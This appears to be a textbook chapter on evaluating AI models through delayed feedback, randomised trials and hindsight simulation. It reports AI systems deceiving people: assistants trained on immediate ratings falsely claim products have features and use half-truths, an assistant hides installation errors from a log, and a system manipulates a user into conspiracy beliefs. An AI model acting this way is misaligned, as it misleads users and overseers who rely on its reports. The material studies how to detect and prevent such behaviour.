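where s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The new element is θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action can earn different rewards depending on which θ judges it. The developer must decide whose verdict counts.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now would score each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each at +100. Let doing nothing score 0. Over three steps, the totals are:

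| Who judges each step | Conspiracy theories at every step | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |

If Bob's later approval is the standard, the best policy is to convert him. He isn't lying or misremembering, and averaging over a thousand Bobs would give the same answer. Planning only one step ahead would remove the incentive if Bob judged each step as it came, because the first showing would score −100 with no later gain to offset it. This doesn't help if the final Bob is the judge, because he rates even a single showing at 100. Planning one step ahead can also cause harm. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses trust later, so a system that ignores the future has an incentive to use it.

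Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles judgement by the final self, because annotators rate an answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them. The resemblance is loose, since annotators rate an answer within minutes and rarely change much in that time. It is much closer for a system that learns from people's reactions months later, because the system has had longer to affect them.

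Serving Bob's original preferences is not a general solution. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that did this would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Following initial preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served this ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

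We can't tell from the ratings alone which Bob to trust. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and comes to love, the table would stay the same, but most people would side with the later judge. The two cases differ in whether the influence seems legitimate, and the ratings don't record that. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have written a great deal about how changing preferences affect rational choice but have hardly considered how they affect autonomy.

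Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some encourage influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that they often permit nothing. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

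EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by a person in state θ. A chatbot that correctly told a shopper which televisions had 8K would probably pass the test. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because his original self objects, but the piano lessons would fail too. If only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether they should build the system at all.

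## Randomising outcomes to separate cause from selection

Suppose users who followed a chatbot's advice to change careers rate their lives higher a year later than users who ignored it. Even if the ratings are sincere and nobody's standards have changed, the new careers may not have caused the difference. People with savings find it easier to leave a job, and they might have given higher ratings anyway. This problem is called selection, and it can distort any comparison between people who chose an option and people who didn't.

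Each user has two potential ratings, one that she would give after changing careers and one that she would give after staying. Nobody can observe both. Suppose 2,000 users have these potential ratings on a ten-point scale:

| | If they change careers | If they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users with savings | 7 | 6 |
| 1,000 users without savings | 4 | 5 |

If the users with savings change careers and the others stay, the developer sees an average of 7 among the changers and 5 among the stayers. She might conclude that changing careers adds 2 points. Let Y(1) be a user's rating after changing and Y(0) her rating after staying. The gap of 2 points is the sum of two parts:

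effect on changers = average Y(1) of changers − average Y(0) of changers = 7 − 6 = 1

selection = average Y(0) of changers − average Y(0) of stayers = 6 − 5 = 1

The second part would exist even if nobody had changed careers. If a developer trusted the 2 points and trained her chatbot to advise everyone to change careers, it would make the users without savings worse off.

Suppose a fair coin had decided whether each user changed or stayed. The changers and the stayers would each include about 500 users with savings and 500 without, so both groups would have an average rating of about 5.5. The difference would be close to zero, which is the correct average effect for the 2,000 users. The coin would also balance, on average, differences the developer hasn't thought of. She could instead have compared users with similar savings, but only if she had known that savings mattered.

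### Advice that people can ignore

A developer can't assign careers at random, as a shop can give away televisions by lot, but she can randomise a chatbot's advice about whether to leave a job. Users then choose whether to follow the advice, so comparing those who did with those who didn't reintroduces selection. Comparing everyone told to leave with everyone told to stay keeps the groups random, but it measures the effect of the advice, which understates the effect of leaving because many people ignored what they were told.

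The usual correction, called the Wald estimator, is to divide by the difference in uptake:

effect of leaving = difference in average rating / difference in the share who leave

Suppose 30% of users will leave their jobs whatever the chatbot tells them, and will rate their lives at 7. Another 50% will stay regardless and rate their lives at 6. The remaining 20% will do as the chatbot advises, and will give a rating of 6 if they leave and 5 if they stay. Among the users told to leave, 50% leave and the average rating is 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.3. Among those told to stay, 30% leave and the average is 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.1. The estimate is (6.3 − 6.1)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 1, which is the effect of leaving on the 20% who do as the chatbot advises. The other 80% add the same amount to both averages, because the advice doesn't change what they do.

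This works only if the chatbot's advice is random, changes what some people do (otherwise the denominator is zero), and leads nobody to do the opposite just to be contrary. The advice must also affect ratings only by changing whether people leave, which is the hardest condition to guarantee. If the advice to leave also unsettled everyone who received it and lowered their ratings by 0.1, the difference between the groups would fall to 0.1 and the estimate to 0.5. Dividing by a small difference in uptake magnifies any such side effect.

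### Deciding by coin toss

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) applied this method to major life decisions. In January 2013, Steven Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website for people struggling with a decision, and advertised it through his podcast and blog, Reddit and newspaper articles. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their current happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. They could also name a friend or relative who would answer questions about them later. The site then tossed a virtual coin and, depending on the result, told them either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long.

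People made 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Two months later, people whose toss favoured a change were 25 percentage points more likely to have made it than those whose toss went against it. The difference was 36 points for less important decisions, such as going on a diet, and 11 points for important ones. Even among people who had been certain they would make the change, fewer than half had made it after two months if the toss went against it.

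The table compares people who made a change with people who didn't, first directly and then with the coin-based estimate. Happiness is on a ten-point scale. Answers to the other questions run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for people who were unsure or felt no different.

| | Important decisions, direct comparison | Important decisions, coin-based estimate | Less important decisions, coin-based estimate |
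|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after two months | 0.78 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Happiness after six months | 1.01 | 2.15 | −0.08 |
| Made the correct decision (two months) | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Would decide the same with perfect foresight (two months) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Better off than at the toss (six months) | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

For important decisions, the effect on happiness was uncertain after two months but clear after six. People told to make a change were about 0.24 points happier than those told not to, and Levitt divided this by the difference in uptake, 0.112, to get the figure of 2.15. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4, so the coin toss provides good evidence of a benefit without showing precisely how large it is. Estimates for single questions are even less certain. After two months, people told to move house were only 0.4 percentage points more likely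 to have moved than those told not to. Dividing by this difference gives an estimated effect of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. Someone who is truly undecided should expect to be about equally well off either way, so a large average gain from changing suggests a mistake. One objection is that Levitt's participants may not have been trying to maximise happiness. The students whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed often chose a higher income over the option they expected to make them happier, and few called this an error. But Levitt's participants were also asked about the decision itself, which let them count whatever mattered to them, and their answers also favoured changing.

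For the less important decisions, making a change had no detectable effect on happiness but made people considerably more confident that they had decided correctly. Someone who got a tattoo may like it without being any happier with her life, or she may be defending a choice she can't easily undo. Across all the decisions, the correlation between happiness and believing that one had decided correctly was only 0.18 after two months. Even with perfect randomisation, a developer would get different answers depending on whether she asked people how happy they were or whether they had decided correctly.

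### Checking the answers against a friend's

Many people never answered the follow-up surveys. Of those who had named a friend, 77% completed at least one, compared with 58% of those who hadn't. Levitt received 13,935 responses after two months and 8,159 after six, so he needed to know whether the people who didn't respond differed from those who did. He could check this using the friends' answers.

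According to the friends' reports, 86% of people who had obeyed the coin on an important decision answered the two-month survey, compared with 81% of those who hadn't. Levitt estimates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions after two months, and 25 to 30% after six. There is also weak evidence that people who had made a change were especially likely to answer if they were happy. If so, this would inflate the direct comparison by roughly 10 to 20%.

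If people who obeyed the coin were more likely to answer, changers would be overrepresented among respondents who got heads, and non-changers among those who got tails. The coin-based estimate would then mix the effect of changing with the selection bias that affects the direct comparison, and Levitt notes that the error could go in either direction. Extra answers from happy changers should matter less to this estimate, because they can come from both the heads and tails groups. It would be more damaging if happy people were more likely to answer after heads and unhappy people after tails. For important decisions, Levitt found no sign of this. Among people whose friends considered them happier than average, 77% of those who got heads answered after six months, as did 75% of those who got tails. Among less happy people, the figures were 66% and 63%.

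People might also have lied. After two months, 61% said they had followed the coin on an important decision, while their friends put it at 57%. If the friends are right, the true difference in uptake is smaller than reported, so the effect on happiness is larger than the estimate. If people exaggerated their happiness after a change, the estimate would be too high. Levitt therefore repeated the direct comparison using friends' ratings of each person's happiness. After six months, people who had made a change were ahead by 1.34 points in their own ratings and by 1.41 in their friends' ratings, so there was little sign of exaggeration. However, people who exaggerate their happiness to researchers may do the same to friends, and there were too few friends to repeat the coin-based estimate.

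Even with these checks, the participants were not typical. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's work. The coin-based estimate applies to an even narrower group, the undecided people whose behaviour the coin changed, so it can't be used to predict how divorce would affect a happily married couple. People who ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs may also be undecided, but few of them would let a coin decide.

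### Following a chatbot's advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with a chatbot. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people who were broadly representative of British adults. Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a then widely used OpenAI model. In eight of the nine conditions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Across these eight, the researchers varied whether they told the model to emphasise safety, whether they told it to suggest concrete actions, and whether they gave it personal information about the user. In the control condition, people discussed a hobby or interest.

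About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, scoring 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being. By the second session the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The advice changed what people did, or at least what they said they had done, but had no detectable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of chat helped a little or neither did.

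Without the control group, an evaluator could easily have credited the advice with improving people's well-being. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. But in the control group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies also did better than those who didn't, by 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely to take advice and more likely to feel better anyway.

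The Wald estimator is probably unsuitable here because it requires that assignment affect well-being only through whether people follow the advice. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised later well-being by 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.041 gives an effect of about 1.2, eleven times the gap between those who followed the advice and those who didn't. More likely, personal information also helped in other ways, for example by making the conversation more pleasant or the advice better. If so, the estimate has no useful meaning.

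Participants also rated the conversation as soon as it ended. Those who said they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to do so, and those who found it surprising were somewhat more likely. Ratings of how valuable the advice was to them personally didn't clearly improve predictions of who would follow it. Luettgau and colleagues compared these ratings with whether people followed the advice, not with their later well-being, so the analysis doesn't show whether highly rated conversations did people more good.

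In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with a coaching chatbot, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. They analysed the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. Immediately after setting their goals, the chatbot group was more satisfied than the questionnaire group (d = 0.52, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores). Two weeks later, the two groups had made almost the same progress towards their goals (d = 0.08, not significant), and their satisfaction no longer differed significantly.

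The immediate ratings were of some use. The chatbot ranked first on both satisfaction and progress, and it led to more progress than no help did (d = 0.33). Across the whole sample, people who were more satisfied at the start also tended to make more progress (correlation 0.30). But a developer who relied on the immediate ratings would have greatly overestimated the advantage of a conversation over a written form, at least for progress in the first two weeks.

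One conversation can have a more lasting effect. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports on a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. In an exploratory analysis of 173 people, distress after a month had fallen by 9.84 points among the users who responded and by 7.26 points in the control group (d = 0.26). This benefit may have been easier to detect than a change in general well-being because the chatbot addressed one specific source of distress.

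### What people would accept to give up Facebook

Randomised experiments can also compare what people feel with what their choices suggest they value. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation increased their subjective well-being. Economists can measure how much people value a free service by how much money they would want for going without it, and by that measure, losing Facebook should have made people worse off.

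This would have been hard to establish without random assignment. Someone who chooses to quit Facebook may have just started a demanding job or ended a relationship, and either could change how she feels.

The two measures can be consistent. People who deactivated spent more time with family and friends but knew less about the news, and a person might reasonably accept being a little less happy to stay informed. However, deactivation also made people value Facebook less and use it much less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers benefit.

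If users had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, their later valuations are better evidence of its value to them. But four weeks away may also have weakened a habit or changed what they wanted to do with their evenings, in which case their earlier valuations weren't mistaken at the time. Random assignment shows that deactivation caused the change, but not whether users corrected a forecast or changed their preferences. A reward model trained on the earlier valuations would score Facebook higher than one trained on the later valuations, and one trained on well-being might score using Facebook below not using it.

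### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For this, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With n people in each group, the standard error of a standardised difference is about √(2/n), so

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 16/d²

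Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. An effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, while an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in total.

Researchers often plan for more people than the rule gives. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied how personalised chatbots affected people who sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. The rule gives 178 people per group for an effect of 0.30, but the researchers aimed for 380 because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect and a stricter threshold to allow for testing many outcomes. In the end, 992 people took part across three groups.

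A trial needs many more people if they can ignore the advice. When the advice changes uptake by a share c, the difference between the groups shrinks from d to c × d, so each group needs about 16/(c × d)² people. If leaving a job had an effect of 0.1 and advice changed uptake by 11 percentage points, as the coin did for important decisions, a developer would need about 132,000 people per group. A popular chatbot has that many users, but only some of them are deciding whether to leave a job.

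A measurement taken before the trial can greatly reduce these numbers. If its correlation with the later measurement is ρ, adjusting for it multiplies the required sample by about 1 − ρ². The well-being score in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 items, and people's scores in different sessions had correlations of at least 0.89. A correlation of 0.89 would reduce 1,600 people per group to about 330, which helps to explain how the trial could rule out all but very small lasting gains with only 256 people in its control group. Answers to a single question are less stable. Happiness in the two surveys that followed the coin toss had a correlation of 0.47, which would reduce 1,600 only to about 1,250.

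### What researchers cannot randomise

Researchers may not make randomly chosen married couples divorce. Levitt avoided forcing anyone by recruiting people who were already undecided, obtaining their consent and leaving them free to ignore the coin. Even so, 1,686 of the tosses were about leaving a partner and 415 about having a child, and the partners affected had not necessarily agreed to the experiment. Levitt also hid the exact purpose of the study so that people wouldn't adjust their answers to suit it.

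Trials with chatbots need their own protections. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to check each reply and replace harmful advice before anyone saw it. A later review found that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages had potentially contained such advice, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the check. The researchers also chose not to vary how serious people's problems were, which would have been very hard to justify. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot for their trial that the model sometimes heightened the emotional tone of a conversation, so they changed its instructions. Afterwards, the team told all participants which version they had used and offered to delete their data.

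A developer can randomise between two replies when she has no good reason to think that one is worse for the user. She can't falsely tell randomly chosen shoppers that a television has 8K to measure their disappointment. Randomised data will therefore contain few of the outcomes that a chatbot most needs to avoid, so she will need other evidence about them, such as complaints or simulated outcomes.

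### Averages and individual values

In the example of the 2,000 users, the average effect of changing careers was zero, although every user would have gained or lost a point. The developer could have discovered this by recording savings and analysing the two groups separately. But she can only split users by characteristics she has measured, and each split leaves fewer people in each group.

Some differences between people remain hidden however large the trial is. Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to one of two study plans. Half of the people who get plan A rate it 8 and the other half rate it 4, and the ratings for plan B split the same way. Perhaps each person would have given both plans the same rating. Or perhaps everyone who would rate A at 8 would rate B at 4, and everyone who would rate A at 4 would rate B at 8. The trial produces identical data in both cases, but a person's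 rating depends on the plan only in the second case, where the wrong plan lowers it from 8 to 4.

The same difficulty applies to harm. Luettgau and colleagues checked whether some people got worse even though the averages stayed stable. In every condition, roughly 6 to 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or showed a reliable increase in symptoms. Since the rates were similar, the advice probably did not cause widespread deterioration. But the rates would also be similar if the advice had harmed some people and protected an equal number of others.

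When an experience is brief and reversible, each person can try both options several times in random order. For example, someone could switch between two study plans at random for a few months, then compare her ratings to see which suited her better. This wouldn't work for careers or children, because the first experience changes the person before she tries the second.

For decisions like those, people's own choices contain information that random assignment discards. The users with savings changed careers, the users without savings stayed, and each group did what was better for it. Comparing their ratings exaggerated the benefit of changing careers, but a developer could have correctly inferred which users were better off changing just by looking at who chose to change. Assigning the choice by coin flip would have given her an accurate average benefit but no way to tell which users were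 better off changing.

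## Training language models on feedback given after the outcome

In January 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a training method in which the evaluator judges an answer only after finding out what the user did with it and how it turned out. The method simulates such outcomes because a developer can't, for example, sell randomly chosen shoppers the wrong television to see how they react.

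### Foresight value and hindsight value

An annotator who judges an answer straight away can only report its foresight value, the total reward she expects to follow from it. If she waits, she can report its hindsight value, the total reward that has followed so far. Let r_t be the reward t steps after the conversation, and let the discount factor γ make later rewards count less. Over N steps, both values are averages of the same sum:

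r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … + γ^N r_N

For the foresight value, the average runs over the futures the annotator imagines. For the hindsight value, it runs over the futures that the world produces. A chatbot can change the first set of futures just by what it tells her, so her rating has two parts:

foresight value = true value + (expected value − true value)

Training on this rating rewards a model equally for increasing the true value and for increasing misplaced optimism. Increasing the true value may be difficult, or impossible in a shop where no set has 8K, but one false sentence is enough to raise expectations. The shopper who was 95% sure that her set had 8K expected a value of 0.90 and got −1, so 1.90 points of her rating were misplaced optimism. The same problem arises if annotators judge replies by their regret in the machine-learning sense, because that judgement also depends on what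 they expect to happen next.

Inflated expectations may do little harm if the user would have made the same decision anyway. In the marketplace they changed what people bought.

Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison based on N steps of hindsight gets close to a comparison of the full consequences as N grows. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

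With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. A short wait is enough for a television, because the buyer learns on the first evening whether it has 8K. Advice to change careers may have most of its effects decades later, so a rating after a year could miss them. The proof also assumes that people assess past rewards accurately, and this assumption fails when someone remembers a three-hour repair by its worst moment and its end.

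### From conversation to training data

Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, to play the customers. A typical customer needs a cordless vacuum cleaner and visits two online shops that stock the same three vacuum cleaners. Each shop has a chatbot. One says none of the three is cordless, while the other says options A and B are.

The simulated customer then decides in each shop whether to buy A, B or C or leave with nothing. It first reasons in writing, and the researchers then take the option it gives the highest probability as its choice. In this case it buys nothing in the first shop and buys B in the second.

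Next, the system reveals the outcome, for example that B has a cord. The customer then says which shop gave better service, and this pairwise choice goes into the training data. For each assistant, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such choices and used 10,000 for training. They trained some assistants with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and others with DPO.

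For comparison, they trained other assistants on choices made straight after the conversations, before the system revealed anything. Everything else stayed the same, including the form of the judgement.

There were two versions of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer received only the limited information a real buyer would get, such as whether the item she bought had the feature she needed. With oracle hindsight, she received all the information.

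### Results with simulated customers

To check whether the assistants helped, Liang and colleagues scored each visit without using the customer's opinion. Leaving without a purchase scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying something with the feature scored 1, unless the customer also wanted the lowest price. In that case,

utility = price of the cheapest item with the feature / price paid

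One customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. Buying C would score 1,438/1,438 = 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said B was the most affordable 8K set, and the customer bought it, which scored −1 if B lacked 8K. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

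The formula is crude, because a customer who pays ten times the lowest price still scores 0.1, which is better than the score for walking away. But it captures most of what matters to a customer with one firm requirement.

The table gives averages for assistants built on Llama-2-7b, a small model with 7 billion parameters. Ratings run from −1 to 1. SimPO, like DPO, needs no separate reward model.

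| Training algorithm | Immediate feedback: rating | Immediate feedback: utility | Partial hindsight: rating | Partial hindsight: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| SimPO | 0.94 | −0.49 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet their average rating was close to the maximum. During training on immediate feedback, utility fell while ratings rose. Both rose when training used hindsight, and the results differed little between partial and oracle hindsight.

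*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what immediate feedback had taught these assistants. When the product data showed that the cheapest item lacked the required feature, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the data didn't mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, which had changed much less than its claims. Training therefore seems to have weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims without confusing it about the products.

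Some of the damage came from statements that were literally true. For example, an assistant can mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Such half-truths were associated with a drop in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, while the drop for unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. This counts in favour of hindsight feedback, because a reviewer who checks sentences one at a time could approve a half-truth that a disappointed buyer would object to.

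The version of the RLHS paper that appeared in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026 adds two settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training substantially improved alignment across all three settings. They also tested more generally whether the assistants were truthful and whether they invented facts. Ordinary training on a single task made assistants do worse on these tests, and the assistants trained with hindsight did better on all of them.

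A related method in *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulates the long-term consequences of a model's answers and uses them to refine the rewards. Its average win rate against the strongest alternative was over 70% on several safety benchmarks. But Liang and colleagues ran all the tests of RLHS themselves, so an independent replication would add more evidence than another benchmark would.

### The study with 200 people

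Simulated customers might be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, with 20 people in each of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, half of the people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were Llama-3-8b models trained with DPO.

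The researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. She could ask the chatbot about that feature, ask about the price, or say she was ready to decide. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance. After deciding whether to buy, she rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the item. The regret rate is based on these returns.

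| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14, so they don't distinguish the two assistants. A developer who tested both on ratings from the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the one that served people better. The hindsight ratings differ by 1.06, with a standard error of about 0.19.

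The ratings also became less informative about individual purchases. Among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to get higher utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among people who used the other assistant, which had learned to sound satisfactory whatever was in stock.

These calculations treat the 200 participants as independent, but those given the same scenario and assistant chose from the same prepared replies, so the study is closer to a comparison of ten pairs of conversations. The assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios, and the one trained with hindsight gave none. The direction of the result is probably right because the hindsight assistant did better in most scenarios, but other products or questions could have produced a noticeably larger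 or smaller gap.

### Wrong facts and wrong forecasts of feeling

The participants evaluated only the finished assistants. During training, all the feedback came from a language model. To check whether the model was a good substitute for people, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people and compared the majority's preferred shop with the model's. The two choices matched in all ten scenarios, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true match rate of about 74%. A majority vote also hides disagreement. If 16 people prefer one shop and 14 prefer the other, the model can match the majority while differing from almost half of the people.

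The researchers also told participants what to want. In real life, a woman who asks for 8K may buy a TV without it, find the picture superb and stop caring about 8K, but in the experiment she would still score −1. Giving participants fixed requirements makes the scoring clear, but it assumes that people value what they say they require, so the study can't show whether living with an outcome would have changed their minds.

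Buyers learned that their item lacked the feature by reading about it a few minutes after choosing it, not by using a television, and they could return it at once. A return shows that a buyer no longer wants the item, but she may be angry at the chatbot without regretting her own decision. The "regret rate" is therefore better understood as a rate of reversed purchases.

The study is therefore good evidence that hindsight corrects false factual expectations. It doesn't test whether hindsight corrects wrong predictions about how people will feel, and showing evaluators the outcome may not correct those at all. For example, students who imagined choosing an art poster didn't foresee that being able to exchange it would leave them less satisfied. An evaluator who reads "you kept the poster and could have exchanged it for a month" is also imagining the situation, and would probably make the same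 error.

A simulator could also describe the buyer's feelings, for example by adding that the buyer stopped noticing the picture quality after two weeks. The evaluator would then rely on the simulator's forecast of her reaction instead of making her own. That forecast might be better than hers if the simulator had learned from many buyers' reports, but without such reports nobody could tell whether it was right. *Position* (2026) calls for an optional mode of language models that serves people's long-term well-being, and suggests rewarding outcomes such as reduced regret. Simulation alone can't show whether people's regret has fallen. Real users' follow-up messages provide some hindsight without simulation, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on these messages, such as a complaint that an answer ignored the instructions.

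Liang and colleagues also did not test what happens when evaluators see the product table before judging the conversation. An evaluator who could see that none of the sets had 8K would have marked the false reply down without waiting for a purchase. The benefit may therefore have come from having the facts rather than from seeing the outcome.

Seeing outcomes matters more when evaluators have no reference to check an answer against. Liang and colleagues describe a user who asks for code to fit a curve to data. One program's curve passes through every point, while another's misses some slightly. An evaluator might well prefer the first, although it has fitted the noise and will do badly on new data. Running both programs on new data would show this even to someone who knows no statistics.

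### How wrong a simulator can be

In the marketplace, the outcome came from the shop's own product data, so it was unlikely to be wrong. In most other settings, a developer would need a world model, a system that predicts what happens after each decision. Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that hindsight helps even if the assistant's own world model generates the outcomes, but the marketplace results don't test this claim.

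The argument depends on the simulated outcome being independent of what the assistant said, once the customer has made her decision. Suppose a simulator gets a television's resolution wrong 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot claimed. Buying a set without 8K then has an average simulated value of

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

This is higher than the true value of −1 but still below the 0 for buying nothing, so an honest reply that leads the customer to buy nothing scores higher than a false one that leads her to buy. The same holds for any error rate below 50%.

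Suppose the simulator reads the conversation before it describes the outcome, and 60% of the time it repeats the chatbot's claim. The false reply then has a simulated value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and training rewards the lie again. This could easily happen when the simulator is a language model, because developers often give it the whole dialogue as context. They should instead give it the decision and the facts about the product, and withhold the chatbot's description of it.

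However, it isn't enough for the simulator to be independent of the conversation. An independent simulator might still wrongly predict, 70% of the time, that a famous brand's set has 8K. Buying that set would then have a simulated value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the chatbot would be rewarded for persuading people to buy it, including by lying about the resolution. The simulator's estimates of how good each decision is can be imprecise, but they have to rank the decisions in roughly the right order.

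*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses systems that learn rewards from comparisons while using an inexact simulator to infer what they can't observe. Collecting more comparisons shrinks one part of the paper's upper bound on the error in the learned reward, but not the part that depends on the simulator's accuracy.

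Feedback can make a simulator less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied a model that predicted the results of a robot pushing objects, and whose probabilities were initially close to the truth. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never happened in the given situation. The model then overestimated the danger, so the robot held back from safe pushes. Adjusting the robot's threshold for acting restored the lost performance, but this required knowing the true outcomes. Developers using hindsight simulation should therefore be wary of training the simulator and the assistant on the same kind of comparisons.

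Simulation has an advantage over real outcomes because it removes luck from the evaluator's judgement, provided that the simulator's odds are accurate. A user who takes a good bet and loses can report only the loss, but a simulator can play out her decision a hundred times. The developer could then show the evaluator the whole range of results.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also be wrong about things that have already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, which it calls partial observability. In one example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the user judges its work by reading a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed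 and hid the error.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2 to the user, a failure she knows about is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because she doesn't know anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she values that result at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Value as it looks to the user |
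|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.2 |
| Installs and shows errors | ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0 | ½ × 2 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.9 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors because that looks best to the user, even though showing them is best for her. If she thought that a silent log meant a hidden failure more than half the time, showing errors would look better to her. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the assistant switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

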